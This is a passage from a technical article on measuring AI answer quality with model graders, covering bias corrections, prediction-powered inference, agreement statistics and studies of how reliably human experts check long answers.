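θ = (p + q<sub>0</sub> − 1) / (q<sub>1</sub> + q<sub>0</sub> − 1).

In Chae and colleagues' table, the grader accepts 61.2 of the 72.0 points of correct answers, so q<sub>1</sub> is 0.85. It rejects 27.1 of the 28.0 points of wrong answers, so q<sub>0</sub> is 0.968. The corrected score is (0.621 + 0.968 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.968 − 1) = 0.72.

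The corrected score has to be 0.72 because the error rates and the score come from the same answers. The formula becomes useful when the grader scores unlabelled answers. If it accepted 70% of a later version's answers, the corrected score would be about 82%. The size of the correction depends on how often the system is right, so adding a fixed ten points would not work. With the same error rates, the grader's score is 6 points too low for a system that is right half the time and 13 points too low for one that is right 90% of the time.

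The correction assumes that the human labels are right, that the grader accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, and that its two error rates are the same for the new answers as for the labelled ones. It also adds uncertainty, because q<sub>1</sub> and q<sub>0</sub> are themselves estimates. With an unlimited supply of model verdicts, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

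[(1 − θ)² × q<sub>0</sub>(1 − q<sub>0</sub>)/m<sub>0</sub> + θ² × q<sub>1</sub>(1 − q<sub>1</sub>)/m<sub>1</sub>] / (q<sub>1</sub> + q<sub>0</sub> − 1)²,

where m<sub>0</sub> and m<sub>1</sub> are the numbers of wrong and correct answers among the labelled ones. With 200 labels split as in the fire-safety table, the margin of error is ±5.4 points. A team that ignored the grader and simply averaged the 200 human labels would have ±6.2, so the grader has contributed very little.

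Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that a grader that is equally good at recognising correct and wrong answers must be right at least 85% of the time to be of any use in this correction, even in the most favourable case, where half the answers are correct. A worse grader would make the estimate less certain than the human labels alone. None of the seven graders they tested was good enough on votes from Chatbot Arena, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier test.

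Their paper also gives an example in which about 200 labels produce an interval narrower than 0.1, but this is a poor rule of thumb because the corrected score is zero, which cuts off the lower half of the interval. If half the answers were correct, the same grader would need about 640 labels for an interval of that width, while people grading without it would need 384.

### Prediction-powered inference

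Another method, prediction-powered inference (PPI), uses the labels more efficiently. The model grades everything, people label a random sample, and the team adds the average difference between the human and model verdicts on that sample:

score = (grader's score on the unlabelled answers) + (average of human verdict − grader's verdict on the labelled answers).

Suppose the grader accepts 66% of 10,000 answers. On a random sample of 200 others, it accepts 130 and people accept 150. The average difference is 20/200, or 10 points, so the estimate is 76%. The variance is

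Var(grader's verdict)/N + Var(difference)/n,

with N unlabelled and n labelled answers. If N is very large, only the second term matters, and it is small when the grader and people usually agree.

In the fire-safety table, the difference is +1 for 10.8% of answers, −1 for 0.9% and 0 for the rest. Its variance is 0.108 + 0.009 − 0.099² = 0.107. The variance of a human verdict alone is 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.202. Each human label therefore counts for about 1.9 ordinary labels (0.202/0.107).

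Giving the grader less weight improves this further. The weighted version, PPI++, starts from the human average on the sample and adds only a fraction λ of the gap between the grader's scores on the unlabelled and labelled answers. The best λ is the covariance of the two sets of verdicts divided by the variance of the grader's, here 0.165/0.235 = 0.70. Each label then counts for

1 / (1 − ρ²)

ordinary labels, where ρ is Pearson's correlation between the human and model verdicts. For the fire-safety grader ρ² is 0.573, so a label counts for 2.3. The error-rate correction achieves only 1.3 with the same table. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that PPI always has the lower variance of the two in large samples.

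The table shows how many labels a team would need if its grader and system resembled those in the fire-safety study.

| Margin of error | People alone | PPI | PPI with the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 310 | 165 | 133 |
| ±3 points | 861 | 458 | 368 |
| ±2 points | 1,937 | 1,030 | 827 |

These figures assume an unlimited number of model-graded answers, which few test sets provide. With 200 labelled answers and only 500 others, plain PPI is no better than the 200 labels alone, because the grader's score on 500 answers is uncertain. With weighted PPI, each label still counts for 1.7 labels. A team with a few hundred questions should always use the weight, since in theory it never makes the estimate worse than the average of the human labels.

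Comparing two versions takes more labels than evaluating one. A margin of ±5 points on the difference between them would require about 620 human labels per version without a model grader, or about 265 with weighted PPI. Using the same questions for both versions should lower these numbers.

Twenty human labels can reveal a broken grader, though they are far too few to correct a score. *RAGAL* (2026) describes a technical-support assistant at a government agency that can read records but not change anything. The first rubric compared its answers with what human operators had done, so the grader penalised it for proposing a repair instead of carrying one out. This gave a false hallucination rate of 60%, which the team discovered by checking 20 verdicts. Twenty random checks will almost certainly include an error if a grader is wrong on 30% of answers, but they will find none about a third of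 the time if it is wrong on 5%.

### Can a team reuse its labels for the next version?

A team that changes its system every week can't label answers once and keep reusing the PPI correction, because the average difference between the grader's labels and human labels depends on how many answers are right. For the fire-safety grader, the difference is 9.9 points at 72% accuracy but 5.9 points at 50%. Reusing the old difference would give an estimate of 54% for a system that is right half the time. The error-rate correction would still give 50%, which is why Lee, Zeng and colleagues prefer it.

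Their argument holds only if the grader treats all correct answers alike and all wrong answers alike, whichever system wrote them. The solar-cell study is a clear counterexample because Claude Opus 5.5, grading without references, was far more lenient towards the system that could query a database.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured how much damage this can do. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from the exam collection MMLU-Pro, and Mistral Large graded them. On biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's.

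| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's raw scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Error-rate correction, shared labels | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Error-rate correction, separate labels | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Weighted PPI, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong result worse. Its denominator, q<sub>1</sub> + q<sub>0</sub> − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong answers equally often. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 when grading Qwen's answers and 0.09 when grading Gemma's. The correction divides any mismatch between the borrowed and true error rates by J, which multiplies the mismatch by 2.6 for Qwen's answers and by about 11 for Gemma's. Only weighted PPI identified the better model, but its interval did not contain the true lead.

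Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference between them. This check would have given a clear warning in biology. In mathematics, the difference in J was small enough to be chance, yet the shared correction still gave Qwen a significant lead of 8.9 points when the two models were practically tied. It is safer to label a fresh random sample from each version that matters, but the cost of labelling then grows with the number of versions.

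### Why each label counts for at most two

Dorner and colleagues prove that, for right-or-wrong verdicts, no unbiased estimate based on a random sample of labels has a lower variance than weighted PPI. With any correction of this kind, each label therefore counts for at most 1/(1 − ρ²) labels. Their main theorem shows that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the grader's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the system's answers are. Each label then counts for at most two, so a team would still need at least half as many labels as it would without a grader, however many answers the grader scored.

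Suppose, for example, that a system gets 90 of 100 answers right and the grader judges 90 of the 100 correctly. In the most helpful case, the grader's ten errors are all rejections of correct answers, so it rejects those ten and all ten wrong answers. Every answer it accepts is then correct, and human labels add no information about that group. But half of the 20 rejected answers are correct, and the grader's verdict doesn't show which ones. The remaining variance is 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05, compared with 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09 without the grader, a ratio of 0.09/0.05 = 1.8.

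The proof covers the possible combinations of error rates and shows that this pattern is best for highly accurate systems. The value of a label approaches 2 only as the system's accuracy approaches 100%. In the opposite pattern, where the grader accepts every wrong answer, perhaps because it would have made the same mistakes itself, the value of a label is at most 1.125.

The condition is easy to meet when an older model grades a newer one, or when a grader without a reference has to work out the answer itself. The theorem applies even when agreement is very high. For example, a grader that is right 97% of the time cannot replace more than half the human labels for a system that is right 98% of the time, because a grader that accepted every answer would be right 98% of the time.

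Measured savings were usually smaller than the limit. Dorner and colleagues used leading models of 2024 to grade answers to MMLU, an older exam collection. Combined with the model grades, each human label was worth less than two human labels alone, except when the models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The value of a label also stayed below two when GPT-4 graded each of the six chatbots in MT-Bench. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it stayed below two even when the strongest model graded the weakest. The earlier work on PPI that they review rarely found a gain of more than 50%.

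### Graders that can save more

The theorem does not cover a grader that is more accurate than the system it grades. The fire-safety grader was right 88.3% of the time and the system 72%, so the grader's result of 2.3 does not contradict the theorem. For such cases the proof gives a looser limit of 2b/ε, where b is the system's accuracy and ε is the grader's error rate divided by the system's. Here the limit is 2 × 0.72 / (0.117/0.28), or about 3.4.

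Grading becomes much easier than answering when the grader has a trusted reference. Published kappas can be used to estimate the effect, because for right-or-wrong verdicts the correlation is at least as high as kappa when kappa is positive. The grader in the retail study had a kappa of 0.96 with people, which makes each human label worth about 13 labels. With a reference, Opus 5.5 had a kappa of 0.98 on the solar-cell answers, so each label would be worth about 25. Without a reference, each would be worth 1.5, based on the model's error rates. These figures pool the answers of several systems, and the value for any one system could differ considerably.

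A model grader therefore saves a lot of human labour only when authors already have correct answers and just need the texts compared. Without correct answers, people still have to work out whether each answer is right, and a grader barely reduces that work.

Two refinements help a little. The grader can give a probability instead of a verdict, which made each human label worth slightly more than two labels used without a grader when Llama 3.1 405B graded a model about five points less accurate than itself. A team can also sample human labels and correct the grader's scores separately for each subject. When Claude graded GPT-4 this way, a label was worth more than two in only 6 of 57 subjects.

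### Agreement measures when one label dominates

A team choosing a grader needs to know which agreement measure predicts these savings. Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues (2025) compared several measures in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, using 117 questions from users of Bloomberg Law's legal research service. People and six models rated the relevance of retrieved passages from 1 to 4.

| Grader | Same mark | Cohen's kappa | Krippendorff's alpha | Gwet's AC2 | Spearman |
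|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56% | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Mistral | 42% | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 40% | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 40% | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 30% | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Llama 2 70B | 26% | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.68 |

GPT-4o came first on every measure. Llama 2 70B came last by kappa but second by Spearman's correlation, evidently because it put the passages in a sensible order while using the scale differently from people.

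Pradhan and colleagues recommend AC2 when most answers receive the same mark, which lowers kappa and alpha. Their table is weak evidence for this. Kappa counts a 3 instead of a 4 as complete disagreement, while this version of AC2 gives it nearly full credit. That difference probably explains most of the gap between GPT-4o's kappa of 0.35 and its AC2 of 0.78. The relevance marks were also only mildly skewed. The hallucination marks were far more skewed, but the published agreement figures do not cover them.

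AC2 can also be high when a grader misses most of the wrong answers. Suppose people and a grader each accept 95 of 100 answers, and both reject the same two. They agree on 94%, and kappa is 0.37. For two labels, AC2 sets chance agreement at 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share accepted. Chance agreement is then only 0.095, so AC2 is 0.93. But the grader caught only two of the five wrong answers, and with its help each human label would count as only 1.2 labels. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues for Youden's J, which is 0.37 here and does not depend on how many answers are right. A team that wants to catch errors or correct a score should report J, or sensitivity and specificity separately.

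The legal study also used GPT-4o to compare two retrieval-augmented systems, grading each answer ten times and taking the majority verdict. System B was significantly better on relevance, completeness and correctness, and System A on readability and one of two hallucination measures. Repeated grading reduces random variation in the verdicts, and the significance tests allow for the limited number of questions, but neither corrects for bias in the grader. System B wrote its answers with GPT-4, which is from the same model family as the grader. The smaller differences could easily reflect the grader's preferences.

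### Can the grader take an annotator's place?

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a procedure for testing whether a team can use a model in place of one of its annotators. The procedure needs at least three annotators and between 50 and 100 items.

1. Leave out one annotator. For each item, check whether the model or that person agrees better with the remaining annotators.
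2. Compute f, the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, and h, the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
3. The model beats that person if f is significantly greater than h − ε, where ε is an allowance for the model's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers.
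4. Repeat this for every annotator, with an adjustment for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

On eight of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed. But the result depends heavily on ε. Below 0.05, every model failed on all but one dataset, and above 0.3 nearly every model passed. With the allowance for experts, a model can pass with f at 0.65 and h at 0.80, even though it is somewhat worse than the expert it replaces. That may be acceptable, but the team should state it.

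Skewed labels are a problem here too. Human raters gave 89% of news summaries the top mark for consistency. The weak model Mistral 7B also gave mostly top marks, so it passed on consistency while stronger models failed. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare marks more weight when labels are skewed.

*AltRA-Test* (2026) extends the idea to projects in which different people label different items. It repeatedly draws a panel of human labels for each item, replaces one label with the model's, and tests whether agreement within the panel falls. About 100 items were often enough, and models passed in about half of the cases.

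Both tests treat the human consensus as correct, so they penalize a model for being right where the majority is wrong. A model that always predicted the majority verdict would do perfectly on the first test. A model can also pass and still have a biased average score. For researchers with only one expert, Calderon and colleagues offer a variant that tests whether the model agrees with the expert better than non-experts do.

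### Errors in the human labels

Corrections move the grader's score towards the score the labellers would have given. If the labellers are wrong, the corrected score is wrong too, and more labels will not help. Suppose a system is right 72% of the time, and the labellers carelessly mislabel 10% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. They will accept 0.72 × 0.9 + 0.28 × 0.1 = 67.6% of answers. These random errors do not cancel, because there are more correct answers to reject by mistake than wrong ones to accept. PPI would therefore lower a perfect grader's score from 72% to 67.6%.

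Labellers without the right training are more likely to err in one direction, by accepting fluent answers that are false. If they rejected 5% of the correct answers and accepted 30% of the wrong ones, they would score the same system at 76.8%. The two researchers who labelled the fire-safety answers could rely on official replies. Their kappa of 0.88 implies that they disagreed on roughly 5% of answers. The grader was therefore almost certainly too strict, but the correction could be off by a few points.

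A team can also use laypeople as cheap, biased graders and correct their verdicts with a smaller number of expert labels. Dorner and colleagues point out that their theorem applies to people as well. If the laypeople's majority verdict is right less often than the system being graded, their verdicts can at most halve the number of expert labels needed.

The labelled answers also have to be a random sample. An author without training in the field will be tempted to label the answers that are easy to check and skip the ones that need an expert. The grader probably does better on the easy answers too, so the measured difference between its grades and the human labels would be too small, and the correction would leave much of the bias in place.

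## How well experts themselves check the answers

In medicine, law and science, researchers usually get their human labels from domain experts and treat the experts' verdicts as correct. The few studies that test this assumption suggest that experts miss many subtle errors and often disagree about what makes a long answer good.

### Graders measured against experts

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to compare pairs of chatbot answers in their own fields. Each field had 25 questions, and each pair had one answer from GPT-4o and one from the older GPT-3.5. The experts and GPT-4 each picked the better answer and explained their choice, without a reference answer.

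The dietitians agreed with one another 75% of the time and the psychologists 72%. GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60%, where guessing would give about 50%. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement to 68% with the dietitians and 64% with the psychologists. GPT-4 agreed with laypeople, ten per field, 80% of the time.

These gaps are less reliable than they look. All of GPT-4's agreement rates on overall preference are multiples of 4%, which suggests that each is based on 25 verdicts, one per question. If so, the expert role changed the result on only one question in each field, and the gap between laypeople and experts is only four or five questions. The paper reports that gap as highly significant, but it could be only if the ten raters' verdicts on the same question counted as independent evidence.

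The written explanations are more informative than the percentages. One dietitian objected that an answer did not warn a person with diabetes about the dangers of a ketogenic diet. A psychologist called another answer harmful because it told the reader what condition they probably had based on a few vague symptoms. GPT-4 mostly repeated details from the answers and did not flag such problems. It also tended to equate clarity with detail, whereas the psychologists worried that too much detail could alarm or confuse a patient.

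The gap between grader and experts was far larger in a Polish legal exam. Candidates for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts, have to draft a judgment on a set case. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025), three models wrote these judgments with the help of retrieved laws and rulings. The official examining committee and GPT-4o each marked them out of 100, with GPT-4o using criteria taken from the committee's documents.

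| Author of the judgment | Legal provisions, out of 30: committee | GPT-4o | Analysis of facts, out of 30: committee | GPT-4o | Total: committee | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 28 | 5 | 27 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0 | 28 | 8 | 27 | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik, a Polish model | 0 | 28 | 4 | 25 | 8 | 85 |

The pass mark is 50, so the committee failed all three judgments, while GPT-4o passed them. The committee found that Claude had cited articles that do not exist, that GPT-4.1 had invented a legal problem absent from the case, and that Bielik had dated its judgment before the appeal. GPT-4o largely overlooked such faults. It also rated Bielik's judgment about the same as the other two, which the committee considered much better.

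This is only one case, with three answers and a grader from 2024. It is also unclear whether the grader, GPT-4o, was given the correct legal analysis. Karp and colleagues write in their results that it was, but their description of the set-up mentions only the criteria and the judgment. If GPT-4o did have the analysis, a reference evidently helps much less with a long legal argument than with a number or a date.

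The committee's comments are also open to doubt. According to the paper, the committee faulted Claude for assigning the case to one adjudicator instead of three, and GPT-4.1 for assigning it to several instead of one. All the models worked on the same case, so at least one of these criticisms is wrong, unless the researchers misreported them. The committee members also admitted that the judgments had looked sound at first glance, so a less careful expert might have accepted them.

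Agreement was better on short medical answers. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) turned multiple-choice questions into open ones. One question describes a woman with heavy periods, fatigue and a large tumour, and the official answer is "anaemia, uterine myomas". Six medical experts, who could see the official answers, each judged 200 answers from four models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the same answers, and its agreement with the experts had a kappa of 0.649.

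The experts accepted 220 of the 743 answers in the comparison, putting the models' accuracy at 30%, while the grader accepted 270, putting it at 36%. Given these published totals and that kappa, the two must have agreed on about 84% of the answers, with the grader accepting about 83 that the experts rejected and rejecting about 33 that the experts accepted.

The experts reached a kappa of 0.921 with one another on 15 control questions, but this figure overstates their agreement because the researchers calculated it after removing the one expert whose verdicts on those same questions stood out. The experts also helped by throwing out 167 answers because the question was unclear, invalid or out of date. A test-set author without medical training would often have missed these problems.

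A senior physician then reviewed 74 answers on which one expert had contradicted the unanimous verdict of seven model graders, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In three cases, the official answer was out of date. Among the rest, the graders tended to accept an answer that contained the expected information even if it also included a false remark, and they usually overlooked made-up medical terms, such as mixtures of Polish and English. The experts penalised both. The experts also accepted answers based on a different but valid reading of the question, which the graders usually rejected for not matching the official answer.

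Because all seven graders agreed in these cases, adding more graders would not have revealed the problem. But the experts were not always right. The expert the researchers had excluded accounted for 28 of the disagreements, so the graders may well have been right in many of those.

### Experts measured against planted errors

Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, tested how well experts check deep research reports, which are long answers that an AI system compiles from many online sources. PhD students in five fields, including public health and control theory, each wrote six questions on subjects in which they had published as first author. Each student then chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. For a sample of sentences from each report, the students decided whether the scientific literature as a whole supported each sentence's claim.

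Among these sentences, the researchers hid 143 claims whose status they already knew. The experts knew that there was a hidden test and that their full pay depended on passing it. The researchers produced the hidden claims in two ways:

- **Unsupported claims.** They took a real sentence from a report and inserted an error. One sentence said that about one in 1,000 soil bacteria carries a certain kind of resistance gene, and the altered version said one in 300. Another had listed perseverance among several factors in language learners' listening scores, and the altered version made it the main factor. A third swapped the studies credited with two findings.
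- **Supported claims.** They chose sentences that made a narrow claim and cited a source. A model checked that the source supported the claim, and a person confirmed it.

The researchers needed much less knowledge to alter a sentence than to judge one, because they only had to confirm that their change had made the sentence wrong. When the experts later saw how the hidden claims had been made, they accepted the intended label for 99.3% of those claims.

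Working alone, the experts labelled 87 of the 143 hidden claims correctly (60.8%). The researchers aimed for four unsupported claims to every supported one, and 120 of the final 143 were altered. Marking every claim unsupported would therefore have scored 84%. The experts scored lower because they accepted many false claims.

The paper does not give separate scores for true and false claims, but its totals limit how many planted errors the experts could have caught. If they recognised all 23 supported claims, they caught 64 of the 120 planted errors, or 53%. If they got every supported claim wrong, which is unlikely, they caught 87, or 73%. They therefore missed between 27% and 47% of the planted errors, probably closer to the higher figure.

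Real reports contain fewer errors than the test did. Of the unaltered claims in the test, 27% turned out to be unsupported. An expert who recognises every supported claim and catches 53% of the others would label 87% of these claims correctly. The 60.8% is therefore a poor estimate of how often experts are right in general, but much better evidence that they overlook a large share of subtle errors, even in reports they chose themselves.

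Part of the reason is the amount of work. In a pilot, Huang and colleagues found that a difficult claim could take hours to check and that annotators' attention faded over a long report. Specialists in one branch of language-model research were slower and made more mistakes when they checked a report on another branch. Adding a second expert helped less than expected, because people slightly outside their subject often deferred to the first expert, which raises agreement without making the labels more accurate.

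Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, found similar gaps among scientists who checked answers about their own papers. Ten scientists readily noticed incorrect and incomplete statements. A list of 20 error types seemed to help them find problems they had overlooked, especially subtle fabrications and faulty citations. The evidence comes from interviews without a comparison group, but a checklist is easy to try.

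Expertise still made a difference. One answer described how a microphone array was tested before its first use. The model's developer noted only that the answer lacked detail, while a scientist who knew the project saw that it gave the tests in the wrong order.

### Audit-then-score

Huang and colleagues propose using experts to settle disputes instead of relying on their first verdicts. Their procedure, audit-then-score, works as follows:

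1. An expert labels each claim without help and gives a short reason.
2. An AI agent searches for sources, reads them and gives its own verdict and reasons for the same claims.
3. Wherever the two verdicts differ, the agent's verdict and evidence go to an auditor, who in this study was the same expert.
4. The auditor compares the two sets of reasons and changes the label only if the agent's case is stronger.
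5. The revised labels become the new version of the test, and the agent receives its score against that version.

The experts went through three audits, each with a stronger agent. They did not know how good the agents were, and the researchers told them that both the agents' verdicts and the experts' own contained mistakes.

| Round | Agent | Hidden claims labelled correctly | Claims that needed expert work | Share of expert time |
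|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 86% | 247 | 7.7% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

The three audits together took about half as long as the first round of labelling. A team with less money could choose to audit only some of the disputes. In a replay of the data, settling a random half of them in each round brought final accuracy to 85.3%, and settling a quarter brought it to 76.2%.

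### Better checking or deference?

The improvement could mean that experts judge better when they have evidence to examine, or that they copied agents that were better than they were. For the first audit, converting the published percentages into counts helps distinguish between these explanations.

| Verdict on the hidden claims before the audit | Claims | Label correct after the audit |
|---|---|---|
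| Expert and agent both right | 64 | 64 |
| Expert wrong, agent right | 40 | 32 |
| Expert right, agent wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Expert and agent both wrong | 16 | 0 |

The experts mostly checked the agent's verdicts in this round rather than simply accepting them. They scored 80%, while an expert who always accepted the agent's verdict would have matched its score of 73% (104 of 143). They adopted the agent's verdict in 32 of the 40 cases where it was right and they had been wrong, but in only 4 of the 23 where it was wrong and they had been right.

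The DeepFact result is more encouraging than the one from TREC's citation checks, where assessors who saw GPT-4o's label agreed with it more often, but their objections were not much better. The DeepFact experts had already given a verdict before they saw the agent's label, and the label came with sources and reasons. Either difference could explain why they resisted the label better, but no experiment has compared the two arrangements directly.

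Deference is harder to rule out in the later rounds. The last agent, which used GPT-5, scored 87.2% on the whole test, so an expert who simply followed it might also have scored close to 90.9%. The 87.2% is slightly suspect, because the agent had helped revise the labels used to score it. The study also had no group of experts who rechecked their claims without an agent, so some of the rise may come from taking a second look.

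Experts may not be necessary for settling disputes. When Huang and colleagues had one agent audit another, the result was more accurate than the audited agent's alone in every combination they tried. The auditing agent, like the human expert, could draw on two sets of evidence. Weaker and stronger auditors did about equally well, which suggests that finding the evidence was harder than choosing between the two sides.

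The last row of the table shows the more basic weakness. If the expert and the agent make the same mistake, there is no dispute and nobody looks again, so none of those 16 labels improved in the first audit. A stronger agent can reopen some of them later, but an error shared by the expert and every agent stays in the test permanently. The researchers can count such errors only on the hidden claims, not on the other 478 claims in the test.

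Disagreements between a model and expert labels are still an easy way to find bad labels in existing tests. Huang and colleagues compared their agent's verdicts with the labels in ExpertQA, a set of answers that experts had checked for factual accuracy. They gave 30 of the disputed claims to new experts, who saw neither the old label nor the agent's verdict. The new experts agreed with the agent on 28. However, they were allowed to use language models in their research, which may have influenced their verdicts.

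### When experts want different things

Experts should in principle agree on a factual claim, since it is either supported or not, but they have less reason to agree on which of two long reports is better. Hwang, Naik and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research laboratory, studied such comparisons in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026). They hired five annotators, four with PhDs and one with a master's degree, to rank reports that answered computer-science questions. Two annotators ranked each set of three reports, which came from different systems, and ties were allowed.

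The annotators gave the same verdict on 55.0% of the pairs of reports. This figure counts a pair as a disagreement if one annotator saw a tie and the other had a preference. According to the paper, giving half credit for such pairs would raise agreement to 82.9%, but half credit can add at most 22.5 points, for a total of 77.5%. Full credit could produce the 82.9% figure, and the annotators would then have directly contradicted each other on about 17% of the pairs.

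The annotators probably disagreed more because they had different priorities than because they were careless. In a second part of the study, they rated each report separately for relevance, completeness and citations. One annotator's overall preferences most closely followed their ratings for relevance and completeness, while another gave much more weight to whether the citations supported the claims. Two experts could therefore agree on every strength and weakness of a report and still rank it differently.

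The grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with the annotators on 51.6% of the pairs, nearly as often as they agreed with one another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with them on 57.1%, slightly more often than they agreed with one another. In a list of similar tests that Hwang and colleagues compiled, the grader for DeepResearch Bench also agreed with experts more often (71.3%) than the experts agreed with one another (68.4%), but the grader for ResearchQA did so less often (75%, compared with 84% among experts). Such figures are hard to compare across tests because agreement rises when the systems differ more in quality.

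Hwang and colleagues also tested whether people with deeper expertise agree with the grader more or less often. In one version, four annotators chose existing questions within or near their field. In the other, all five wrote questions about their own current or past research. The grader matched the overall preferences of the first group on 65.0% of pairs and those of the second on 57.3%. They conclude that a model can substitute for a researcher who knows the area but not for one who knows the exact topic.

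That may be true, but the evidence is weak. The two figures come from only 60 and 75 pairs, so the gap of 7.7 points could easily be chance. The questions also differed between the two versions, and the researchers had to replace one of the systems. On relevance, though, the grader matched the deeper experts better (54.7% against 43.3%).

In a follow-up, annotators saw cases where they had disagreed with the grader about relevance, along with the grader's reasons. Both groups insisted on their own verdict only about 15% to 17% of the time. The less specialised annotators more often switched to the grader's view, while the more specialised ones more often called the matter subjective. The grader's closer agreement with less specialised people may therefore come partly from their lack of confidence, which can make them easier to sway with a fluent explanation.

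### What expert checking costs

The costs per item in this table are calculated from the reported times and rates of pay.

| Study | Task | Time | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues | Rank three reports | 45–50 minutes | About $25 |
| Hwang and colleagues | Rank three reports and rate each aspect | 90 minutes | About $47 |
| Huang and colleagues | Label and audit one claim over all rounds | About 25 minutes | About $13 |

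Human judgments are slow and expensive to collect. Hwang and colleagues collected 200 sets of rankings from two people each, which comes to roughly 320 hours and $9,800. DeepFact took more than 400 hours for 944 claims, or about $12,000 at $30 an hour. The DeepFact agent with GPT-4.1 checked a claim for $1.16. A version that checked ten related claims together cost $0.21 per claim, but its accuracy fell from 83.4% to 76.3%.

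These rates are also low for many professions. An experienced surgeon or tax lawyer would charge far more than $31 an hour. A reference answer written by an expert, as in *No Free Labels*, can be reused to grade every later version of a system, while a ranking of three reports is of little use once the systems have changed.

### What "agrees with experts" can mean

DeepFact's unaided experts were right on only 60.8% of the hidden claims, so a grader that was always right would have agreed with them on only 60.8%. A grader that was right on 90% of the claims, with errors unrelated to the experts', would have agreed with them on about 59%. One that made exactly the same mistakes as the experts would have agreed with them on every claim. Low agreement can therefore result from the grader's errors or the experts', and high agreement can mean that both make the same mistakes.

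Differences in taste can also make a grader look better than the experts. Suppose that 70% of experts prefer the first of two reports and 30% prefer the second. Two experts chosen at random will agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, while a grader that always picks the more popular report will agree with a randomly chosen expert 70% of the time. The grader matches experts more often than they match one another, without detecting anything they missed. It would also be a poor grader for a team building a tool for the other 30%.

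A claim that a grader agrees with experts is hard to interpret unless the study reports whose verdict it used and how reliable that verdict was. For questions of fact, labels that experts have revised after seeing opposing evidence deserve more trust than their first verdicts, particularly if the experts did well on hidden test claims. For questions of quality, a grader can at best represent the views of one group of experts, and a single score hides how much those experts differ. Asking about accuracy, completeness and citations separately takes about twice as long, but it shows which of these the grader and the experts disagree on.

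An author without training in the field can apply the most useful part of DeepFact. Changing a number, a cause or a qualifier in a trustworthy sentence takes little specialist knowledge, and a few dozen altered sentences, mixed with unaltered ones, can test both a hired expert and a model grader. The mix should resemble what the system really produces, and the results for true and false claims should be kept separate. The method needs trustworthy text to start from, which may not exist for a question that nobody has answered yet.

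## Grading when nobody has the correct answer

Some questions have no reference answer because nobody has settled them yet. For others, the team writing the test set cannot find or afford someone who knows the answer. Teams then check something else, such as whether the answer stays the same when they reword the question, or whether its sources support it. A false answer can pass any of these checks, so teams need to know how much passing raises the probability that an answer is true.

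*Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) proposes classifying checks by where their standard comes from. A known answer, a measurement or the result of running a program is independent of the model under test. Another model's answer is not independent, even if a different company trained that model, because both models may have learned the same mistake.

### Agreement between answers

The cheapest substitute for a reference answer is to ask a model the same question in several ways and trust its answer if it does not change. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested this in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, using finance questions with known answers. They took 200 questions from each of four collections: two levels of the Chartered Financial Analyst exam, an exam for market technicians, and FinQA, which asks for calculations from financial tables. They altered each question in up to ten ways, such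 as translating it or adding irrelevant text, and made three variants of each kind. Despite the paper's title, the models tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, only answered questions and did not grade answers.

The consistency of a set of n answers is

1 − H / log n,

where H is the entropy of the answers, a measure of how mixed they are. The score is 1 if all the answers are the same and 0 if all differ. Zhang and colleagues count a score of at least 0.8 as consistent. With one original and three variants, a single deviating answer already lowers the score to 0.59, so the threshold amounts to requiring unanimity.

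| | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Inconsistent | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |
| All 23,170 observations | 21,156 | 2,014 | 8.7% |

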